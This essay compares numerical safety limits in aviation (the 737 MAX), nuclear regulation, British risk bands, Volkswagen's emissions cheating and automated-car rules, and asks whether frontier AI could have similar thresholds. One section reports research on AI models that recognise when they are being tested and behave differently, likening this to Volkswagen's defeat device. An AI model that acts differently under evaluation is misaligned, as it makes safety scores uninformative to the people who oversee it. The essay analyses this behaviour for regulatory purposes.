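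Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). That rating allowed the failure to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours instead of once in a billion. It also did not require a fault tree or a failure modes and effects analysis, according to the Indonesian investigators quoted by AirInsight. And because the ban on single failures applies only to those that would cause a catastrophe, Boeing could leave MCAS dependent on one sensor.

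The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it at once without exceptional skill or strength, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. FAA guidance supported such assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* recounts that Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had followed this guidance in expecting a response within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer. An internal Boeing document, later an exhibit at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, stated that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic.

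Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which also makes the control column shake and sets off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The real crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered it for most of that time. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appears to have cut the power, but later restored it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

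Boeing probably kept the failure rate within the limit it had chosen. By March 2019 the fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft, none in service for more than two years, and had flown between 1 million and 3 million hours. Three flights had a false activation in that time, which is 1 to 3 per million hours, and the limit for a "major" failure is about 10 per million hours. But two of those three flights crashed, so the rate of catastrophic failures was at least 600 times the limit of one per billion flight hours. Rates calculated from so few events are imprecise, but no plausible correction would bring the crash rate near the limit.

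An international panel concluded that the FAA had left too many decisions to Boeing without proper oversight and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure, which again relied on pilots to respond correctly. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the design. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them three days after the second crash. The limit had determined whether Boeing could sell the aircraft, but once they were in service, FAA experts and managers used their own judgement to decide how to respond.

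The FAA took more than 20 months to let the aircraft fly again and itself made all the compliance decisions on the redesign. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the nose rises too high, and it always leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA and Boeing also found a very rare computer fault that would have required quick action by the crew, and Boeing added a monitor to shut down the false commands it could cause. These changes were meant to ensure that safe recovery from any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system would not depend on how fast pilots react.

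Congress and the FAA also changed the approval process. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* gives instructions for doing so. The same law led the FAA to include US and foreign airline pilots of varying experience when it evaluates training for a new aircraft, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Manufacturers have published a method for predicting crew errors and, in December 2025, one for choosing representative test pilots, according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*.

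The one-in-a-billion figure has not changed. Under the 2024 guidance, applicants should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and should change the design if they can't. Once applicants have shown this, they may still assume, with better evidence than before, that the pilots will respond as required.

### Radiation limits and reactor safety goals

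The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has binding limits for radiation doses but only goals for reactor accidents. Under rules issued in 1991, a plant may not expose a member of the public to more than 1 millisievert a year, or a worker to more than 50. An average American receives about 6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical scans. Workers wear badges that record their dose, so an inspector can check it easily. If an operator breaks the limit, the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence.

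No badge records the risk of a meltdown. In 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC adopted goals for how much risk reactors should add to the risks that people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in any other accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal works out as:

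5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5/10,000,000 a year

A second goal applies the same 0.1% to cancer deaths among people within ten miles of the plant. If about 2 in 1,000 people die of cancer each year, the plant could add up to 2 deaths per million people each year and still meet the goal.

The NRC uses its safety goals to decide, for example, whether a new safety requirement is worth its cost. An operator does not break the law by exceeding them. The commissioners knew how uncertain the calculations were, and basing a licence on them would have led to prolonged disputes about assumptions. In practice, NRC staff often use a simpler goal, that a reactor should suffer serious core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

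The worldwide record is worse, with five melted cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This doesn't prove that American reactors miss the goal, since the total includes old and foreign designs. But Fukushima is a good reason to distrust fault trees that multiply small probabilities together, because one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup power at once.

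Measuring against background risk also means that a rise in other accidents can loosen the safety goal. By the early 2020s, Americans' risk of accidental death had risen to between 6 and 7 in 10,000 a year, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated the goal with that figure, the risk it allows would rise by about a third, even though nothing about the reactors or the people living near them had changed.

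The dose limits come with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The principle is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so that even a small dose does some harm. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the principle and the model, with final rules due by November 2026. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told his department to drop ALARA.

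Critics of ALARA argue that it makes operators spend large sums to avoid doses smaller than the extra dose people get from moving to a high-altitude city. But without it, operators would have no legal reason to reduce doses below the limit. Under the linear model, each year at the public limit of 1 millisievert adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 20,000. That is 25 times the NRC's goal for cancer, although the goal applies to the average risk for everyone within ten miles, while the limit applies to the most exposed person. People who reject the linear model for low doses would put the risk much lower, perhaps at zero, so the dispute over ALARA is partly about how much harm low doses do.

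### Britain's three bands

Britain makes the duty to reduce risk part of the limit. After a long public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk that it considered tolerable. The HSE did so in 1988 and later extended the approach to other industries. It divides risks into three bands by a person's annual chance of being killed:

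- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The activity should not go ahead except in extraordinary circumstances.
- **Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable:** between those figures and 1 in a million. The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million for anyone. The regulator doesn't usually ask for more, though the operator has to keep the risk that low.

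Suppose a filter would cut the annual risk of death for each of 1,000 neighbours from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. Over its 30-year life, it would prevent about 0.9 deaths. An inspector would expect the operator to fit it for £1 million but not for £1 billion. Between those costs, the operator and the regulator have to argue about what "grossly disproportionate" means. British courts have been interpreting that test since a coal-mining case in 1949.

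The HSE based its top figure for workers on the most dangerous jobs that British society still tolerated, and made the figure for the public ten times stricter because neighbours aren't paid to take the risk. This partly answers Fischhoff's complaint about treating people who chose a risk the same as people who didn't. The figures are guidelines, but a 1974 act makes it a legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Britain has in effect combined Kaplow's two kinds of law, using fixed numbers for the highest and lowest risks and case-by-case judgement for those in between, where most of the hard decisions fall.

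### Could frontier AI have numerical risk limits?

The best-known proposal for AI comes from Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who argued in 2024 that companies should state how much risk is too much. A company might say, for example, that its model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They considered these risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, but much harder to check. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the latter for now. They also thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set the acceptable level of risk.

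In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues described a framework in which a company sets a risk tolerance and translates it into pairs of measurements. One measurement tracks danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other tracks protection, such as how well the safeguards resist attack. If the danger measurement passes a set value, the protection measurement must reach its own set value, or development or deployment stops. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the framework borrows from nuclear power and aviation.

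Also in 2025, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended thresholds for "intolerable" risk in eight areas, from biological weapons to discrimination. They urged companies and governments to aim for good thresholds, with a margin of safety, instead of waiting for perfect ones.

A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to translate a limit on risk into a limit on a model's capability. Suppose a government decides that AI models together may add at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a successful attack with an engineered pathogen, and divides this equally among ten developers, so that each may add at most 1 in 10,000. If 50 people a year seriously attempt such an attack with one developer's model, the model may raise each person's chance of success by no more than 2 in a million. A trial would need millions of volunteers to detect an effect that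 small. The limit per person also depends on the number of attackers, and nobody knows whether that is 5, 50 or 5,000.

According to the OECD, some experts at the AI Action Summit doubted that frontier AI could have thresholds like those of aviation and nuclear power. The risks of AI systems are difficult to estimate because the systems are new, general-purpose and keep changing, and there is little data on past incidents. Other experts replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds.

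The reply is historically sound. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed limits on the frequency of radioactive releases in 1967, when civil nuclear power was little more than a decade old, and the Concorde figures were rough guesses that regulators have never needed to replace. Lack of accident data is therefore a weak reason for setting no numerical limit. But Farmer's successors could base their estimates on the failure rates of pumps, valves and pipes, which engineers knew from other industries. An AI model has no comparable parts from which to estimate how often it will give dangerous advice.

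The generality of frontier AI is a more serious problem than its novelty. The calculation for an airliner begins with a list of everything that could go wrong, which is feasible because an airliner has a single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues observe that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier AI are immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer that has not listed the ways its model could cause a catastrophe cannot divide a risk budget among them.

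Aviation's exceptions are another reason not to copy its one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from the probability requirements because calculating their probability isn't practical, and it exempts evacuation slides because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation. In both cases it requires specific design features or demonstrations instead. The outside events that it requires an analysis to consider include lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage. Much of the worry about frontier AI is about deliberate misuse, and aviation has never tried to bring that kind of risk under its limit.

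### Marginal risk

Many proposals for AI, including Koessler's example, limit marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Withholding a chatbot protects nobody if it explains only what people can already read in library books. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for this approach in 2024, arguing that people who warned about open-weight models often failed to compare them with existing tools such as web search.

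The NRC's goals also concern marginal risk, but the 0.1% is a share of risks unrelated to reactors, so building one dangerous plant does not increase the risk allowed for another. If an AI company counts rival models as part of the background, each release that adds risk raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over what was already available, the total rises by 63%, even though every company can truthfully say that it added very little. Moonshot's comparison of its hacking scores with those of closed models has this weakness.

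A company in that position can still fairly argue that once a dangerous model is freely available, withholding a similar one does little good and deprives users of something useful. But that argument applies to each company separately, while the public bears the combined risk. Regulators could fix the baseline at a past date or measure against a world without AI models. They could also limit the total risk and divide it, as the British did with their 100 failure conditions, but someone would then have to tell later developers that earlier ones had used up the allowed risk.

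AI companies could adopt the ban on single failures without estimating any probabilities. A developer would have to show that the failure of any one safeguard would not by itself cause a catastrophe. If a filter failed, for instance, the model would still refuse the request. The hard part would be meeting the FAA's test of independence. If one cleverly worded request can get past both the filter and the model, that is a single failure, and the two safeguards count as one.

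## Vehicle emission limits and the Volkswagen cheating case

A car's exhaust pollution is much easier to measure than the chance of a plane crash, and a laboratory can do it in under an hour. Regulators in Europe and the US have limited this pollution for decades. For most of that time they relied on published laboratory tests, so a manufacturer could build a car that met the limits only during the test. Volkswagen did this with the diesel cars it sold in the US for the model years 2009 to 2016.

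The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Diesel engines tend to produce a lot of them, and the equipment that removes them adds cost and can use extra fuel.

### How a driving cycle becomes a limit

Before a new model goes on sale, a laboratory puts a car of that model on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver follows a published driving cycle, which sets the car's speed for every second, while instruments measure the pollutants in the exhaust. The laboratory divides the mass of each pollutant by the distance driven and compares the result with the limit. Europe's cycle until 2017 was about 11 kilometres long, so a diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre could emit about 880 milligrams over the test. Emissions outside the test, such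 as on a steep hill or a freezing morning, didn't count toward the result.

Europe lowered its NOx limit for diesel cars in steps from 500 mg/km to 180 under Euro 5 and 80 under Euro 6, which began in 2014, according to *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a briefing from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The US limit was stricter. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) explains that a manufacturer's new cars had to average no more than 0.07 grams per mile, or about 43 mg/km. Individual models could emit more if others emitted less. The limit applied for the first 120,000 miles of a car's life, but regulators tested used cars on laboratory rollers, as they did new ones.

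Researchers at the Joint Research Centre had already found that European diesels emitted, on average, four to seven times their limits on certain road routes. Each tighter limit had reduced emissions more in laboratory tests than on the road.

### The West Virginia road tests

That finding prompted the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, to ask West Virginia University to road-test diesel cars sold in the United States. The contract was for only $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

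Thompson and colleagues fitted three nearly new diesel cars with portable emissions measurement systems, which sample the exhaust as a car drives. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed. These two had the same engine, but one stored NOx in a trap while the other broke it down with injections of urea. The third car, from another manufacturer, also used urea. The table gives the cars' average NOx emissions in mg/km, for comparison with the limit of 43.

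| Test | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US cycle, on rollers | 22 | 16 | Not tested |
| Motorway near Los Angeles | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| Los Angeles streets | 989 | 809 | 70 |
| Mountain road | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| San Diego streets | 1,480 | 675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 815 | 53 |

Thompson and colleagues summarised these results as emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit for the first Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times for the second. Faulty instruments can't explain multiples that large. When the team ran the portable and laboratory equipment together on the official cycle, the portable equipment read 15 mg/km and the laboratory's read 18. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have made the cars cleaner, because the official cycle includes a cold start and the urea system barely works until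 it heats up.

The urea-equipped Volkswagen also drove 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. But they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so the equipment could work outside a laboratory.

The third car's result on the mountain road shows why not every gap should be treated as fraud. The car emitted almost ten times the limit there, but the official cycle contains no mountains, and a manufacturer can neglect untested conditions without writing software to detect the test. Road measurements alone can't distinguish neglect from cheating. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone. They suggested that the second Volkswagen might have too small a catalyst or might be saving urea. They also took the good laboratory results as confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended, which was true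 in the sense that Volkswagen had designed them to pass the laboratory test.

### How the software recognised the test

Volkswagen admitted the details in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market when their supervisors realised that they could not meet the new NOx limit with a car that enough Americans would buy. The engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published driving cycles. The car ran its emission controls properly when the driving matched a cycle and cut them back otherwise. Cutting them back could improve performance and fuel economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*.

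Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used similar software in larger engines to inject less urea on the road. Injecting enough to meet emission limits would have required a bigger urea tank, which would have made the boot smaller.

Some engineers objected in late 2006. A supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

Exhaust parts began to fail around 2012, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in test mode too long on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the parts. They kept the software but changed it so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognised a test. They also added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars it had already sold and told owners that the update was an improvement.

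After the West Virginia results came out in 2014, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. Employees blamed technical faults and offered repairs that they knew did not address the cause. The company confessed in September 2015, once it was clear that the regulators would not certify its 2016 diesels for sale without a proper explanation.

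### Penalties and health damage

Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the US, and it said about 11 million worldwide contained the software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil payments of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total is $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each car sold in the US, much of it to buy back or repair the cars or compensate their owners. The department also announced charges against six executives and employees.

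In a 2015 paper in *Environmental Research Letters*, Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated that the extra NOx from 482,000 of the American cars between 2008 and 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. The range is wide because the calculation combines uncertain estimates of how much the cars emitted, how the pollution spread and how many people it harmed.

This is roughly one death for every 8,000 cars. Because no doctor could have traced any of those deaths to a Volkswagen, the families could not have sued. For harm spread this thinly, courts and insurers are a poor substitute for a limit on the pollutant.

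### Did the limit cause the cheating?

On one reading, the limit encouraged the fraud. Volkswagen had no reason to hide its NOx emissions until a high figure could keep its cars off the market, and its engineers knew from the published test cycle exactly what to detect. This is an unusually pure example of Goodhart's law, because the software improved only the measurement.

But without a limit, Volkswagen could have sold equally dirty cars openly, and the air would have been no better unless buyers had objected to the pollution. Some probably would have, since the company advertised the cars as "clean diesel" and the official certificate made that claim believable. A limit that a company can evade may therefore do some harm by reassuring people who would otherwise be suspicious.

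The other reading is that the gap between laboratory and road emissions was a provable offence only because there was a legal limit. Suppose American law had only required manufacturers to publish their NOx scores from the official cycle. Volkswagen could have published 22 mg/km, the car's actual result in the laboratory test. Customers might still have sued over misleading advertisements, but regulators would have had no certificate to withhold and no limit to compare the road results with.

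Prosecutors would have had trouble convicting Volkswagen under a law containing only a limit and a test, because its cars passed the official test. But the Clean Air Act rules also banned "defeat devices", meaning design features that weaken emission controls in normal driving, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine. Manufacturers had to describe and justify any feature that adjusted the controls. Volkswagen broke those rules and lied about it, which led to the charges.

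Europe also banned defeat devices, but its authorities enforced the ban weakly. ICCT (2014) collected measurements from 15 modern diesels over 97 trips and found that they emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit on average. Many manufacturers turned down their emission controls in cool weather and argued that this protected the engine. ICCT (2015) distinguished Volkswagen's illegal software from the legal use of loopholes. From 2020, the EU's highest court interpreted the ban's exception for engine protection narrowly in several rulings, which made that distinction harder for other manufacturers to rely on. The rulings led ICCT to re-examine old test data and estimate how many other models probably contained prohibited devices.

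### Testing on the road

The Joint Research Centre had been studying road tests since 2007, long before the scandal. From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass a road test as well as an improved laboratory test. In the road test, a tester drives the car on public roads with portable equipment attached. In the British version, the Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit drives for one and a half to two hours through towns, countryside and motorways in normal traffic. No two trips are the same, so software can't detect the test simply by looking for a known sequence of speeds.

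The EU did not apply the laboratory limit directly to the road results. It multiplied the limit by a conformity factor:

maximum on the road = conformity factor × laboratory limit

For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, the successive factors gave these road limits:

| Stage | Start for new models | Conformity factor | Road limit for NOx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
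| Euro 6d | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The Commission defended the factors as an allowance for statistical and technical uncertainty, DW reported, and portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory's. But *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) says the 2.1 was meant to let manufacturers adapt gradually. Only the second step, which the Commission first set at 1.5, was supposed to reflect measurement error. By the Commission's own figures, then, more than half of the original 110% allowance was there to give the industry more time. That may have been a sensible compromise, but calling it measurement uncertainty made a decision about how much pollution to accept look like a technical detail.

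Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to use a multiplier in a technical regulation to change the Euro 6 limit, which the EU's legislature had set. The Commission then asked the legislature to approve the factors. According to DieselNet's technical guide *EU*, the European Parliament wanted to abolish them by September 2022, while the member states' governments thought the equipment was still too inaccurate. The two sides had not agreed by April 2021.

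In January 2022 the EU's highest court overturned the 2018 ruling. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. The court therefore did not decide whether the Commission could loosen a limit in this way.

Even so, the road test has worked well. The Joint Research Centre measured 117 cars on the road, about a quarter of them approved before road testing became compulsory. NOx emissions from most of the older diesels ranged up to several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 newer cars met their road limits. The older group included Euro 6 diesels with the same 80 mg/km laboratory limit as the newer ones, so a stricter limit can't explain the difference between them. Europe had lowered the limit for years with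 disappointing results on the road, and cars became much cleaner because it changed the test while keeping the limit the same.

Technological improvement that was already under way could not plausibly explain a gap this large, and neither could any bias at the Joint Research Centre, which belongs to the institution that wrote the rules.

Road tests also apply only within set limits, including a temperature range of −7°C to 35°C, with the upper limit rising to 38°C in a later stage (ICCT, 2022). The rules are more lenient near the ends of that range, and the British testers divide results from cold days by 1.6. A manufacturer could still tune a car to be clean within these limits and dirty outside them. The US tried to avoid that problem by making its tests less predictable. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced a week after accusing Volkswagen that it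 would add screening for defeat devices to its checks, and it told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet.

Europe's latest standard, Euro 7, began to apply to new models on November 29, 2026, and also covers brakes, tyres and battery wear (Euronews, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes*, 2026). It keeps the NOx limit for diesel cars at 80 mg/km. One of its supporting regulations, reproduced by the Norwegian EU law guide Europalov, calls for a strong ban on anything that changes a vehicle's emissions between compliance tests and real driving.

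### AI models that recognise tests

AI researchers have compared Volkswagen's software with models that can tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed leading models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked which was which. The best models did much better than chance, though not yet as well as people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The two companies also found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to break rules covertly.

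A good safety score from such a model may be no more informative than Volkswagen's 22 mg/km. The score correctly describes the model's behaviour in the test, and a government that based a limit on it would limit only that behaviour.

The comparison does not hold for responsibility, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately and left emails about it. A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, perhaps because test scenarios tend to be tidier than real life. An inspector would then find no equivalent of Volkswagen's steering-wheel check in the code, nor a supervisor who had approved one. A ban modelled on the defeat-device rules would therefore have to cover a model's behaviour even if nobody designed it.

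Developers can copy part of Europe's fix by making tests more realistic and checking samples of what their models do in actual use. This should catch misbehaviour that is common and fairly minor in each instance, like the NOx emissions from a single car. It is much less suitable for a model that conceals an ability to help someone make a biological weapon, because the first evidence from actual use might be an attack.

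## Rules for how automated cars must drive

Automated cars are AI systems that already have to follow written rules about how to behave, and other road users can often see when a car breaks them. Governments have written these rules as an equation, as a comparison with a good human driver, and as a duty to argue, with evidence, that the car is safe. The US government has so far imposed none of these nationally. It collects crash reports and steps in when it finds a defect.

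### An equation for dangerous lane changes

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while someone in the driver's seat stays available to take over. It came into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. One clause deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid hitting it if:

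time to collision > relative speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

The time to collision is the number of seconds until the cars touch if neither changes speed. It equals the gap between them divided by their closing speed. Speeds are in metres per second. This time is counted from the moment the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres past the lane marking.

The 6 in the equation is a braking rate of 6 metres per second per second. A car closing on another car at 20 m/s that brakes at this rate needs 3.3 seconds to match the other car's speed. Its closing speed averages 10 m/s over that time, so the gap shrinks by 33 metres. Without braking, the car would have closed that distance in 1.67 seconds, which is why the equation divides the speed by 12 instead of 6. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take hold.

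| Closing speed | Time for braking | Time for delay | Required time to collision | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.83 s | 0.35 s | more than 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 1.67 s | 0.35 s | more than 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The braking rate in the equation involves a choice as well as physics. Many cars can brake at about 9 m/s² on a dry road, and at that rate a car closing at 20 m/s would need only 1.46 seconds. If another driver cuts in and leaves 1.7 seconds before impact, the automated car may be physically able to avoid the crash, but it doesn't have to under the equation.

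The equation also requires that the other car hold its speed and that its sideways movement have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, according to a clause reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database. The equation therefore doesn't cover a driver who swerves in and brakes at the same time. For situations that the regulation's specific clauses don't cover, the standard is what a competent and careful human driver could do to reduce the risk.

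An exact rule is easy to check. Wagner, of the German Aerospace Centre, has described how to begin building such a lane-keeping system into a traffic simulator, where a researcher could run thousands of cut-ins. But the equation covers one manoeuvre on one type of road, and nobody is going to write a separate equation for each of the cyclists, roadworks and children on a city street.

### The careful and competent driver

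Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses the standard of "careful and competent" driving, which is the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. A court decides after the event whether a driver fell below that standard, so it is a clear example of Kaplow's case-by-case judgement.

Manufacturers need to know whether their software is careful before a court rules on it, so the Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. In June 2026 the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) asked for views on a draft of the principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on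 public roads. The draft has ten principles, and the consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

Officials broke the standard down into behaviours so that it could be tested. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups these under five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. An examiner can't measure carefulness directly but can measure, for example, how much a car slows down when parked vans hide the pavement, and someone must then decide how much slowing is enough.

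The British benchmark is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. It is also harder to check against crash records. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, assesses how well its cars avoid collisions by comparing them with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. But it says it can't readily calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

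### The safety case

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are split into two regulations because countries belong to two different treaties. One treaty is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other also includes countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The earlier Regulation 157 took legal effect seven months after adoption, so at the same pace the new approval rules would take effect in early 2027.

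GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the version for the second treaty requires. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning internal procedures for finding and dealing with hazards. It must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on it after deployment. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the car can safely handle the whole driving task.

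In one part of a safety case, a manufacturer might claim that its car will stay stopped for a school bus. It could support this with 50,000 simulated encounters, 200 on a track and a year of road data. It would also have to argue that this evidence covers the situations the car will meet, such as a bus half hidden by a lorry, and explain what happens if the camera misses the flashing lights. An assessor can then challenge any step in the argument.

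*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. The draft therefore has no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said at the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

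This approach suits a machine that will meet situations no regulator has listed, and it keeps a manufacturer from tuning its software to one published test, as Volkswagen did. But it depends heavily on the manufacturer's own assumptions and on whether the regulator knows enough to challenge them. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX was also a structured argument with evidence, and it was wrong about how pilots would react. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

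### Crash reports in the US

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that companies at first had to report any physical contact, however slight. One report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold, bringing it closer to the one at which human drivers must call the police.

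Companies don't have to report how far their cars have driven, so outsiders usually can't calculate a crash rate from the crash reports. Waymo is an exception because it publishes its mileage voluntarily. NHTSA hasn't set a crash rate above which a company must stop operating, but it can use the reports to open an investigation and seek a recall.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo researchers published the newest peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into 11 types. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of fault. It also reports reductions of 92% in crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% in those that injured cyclists, and 82% in those that injured motorcyclists.

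Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026. The rates below are the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles. The last column gives approximate totals calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo's crashes against the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 against 58 |
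| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 against 437 |

The human benchmark comes from police records of all passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it to give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without this second adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage to 74%, which is still very large. Waymo doesn't adjust the serious injury rate for underreporting, but it marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't obtain a police report in time. Because there were only three serious crashes, a few missing reports could affect the comparison.

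A study by Teoh and colleagues, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an independent check. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers'. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often.

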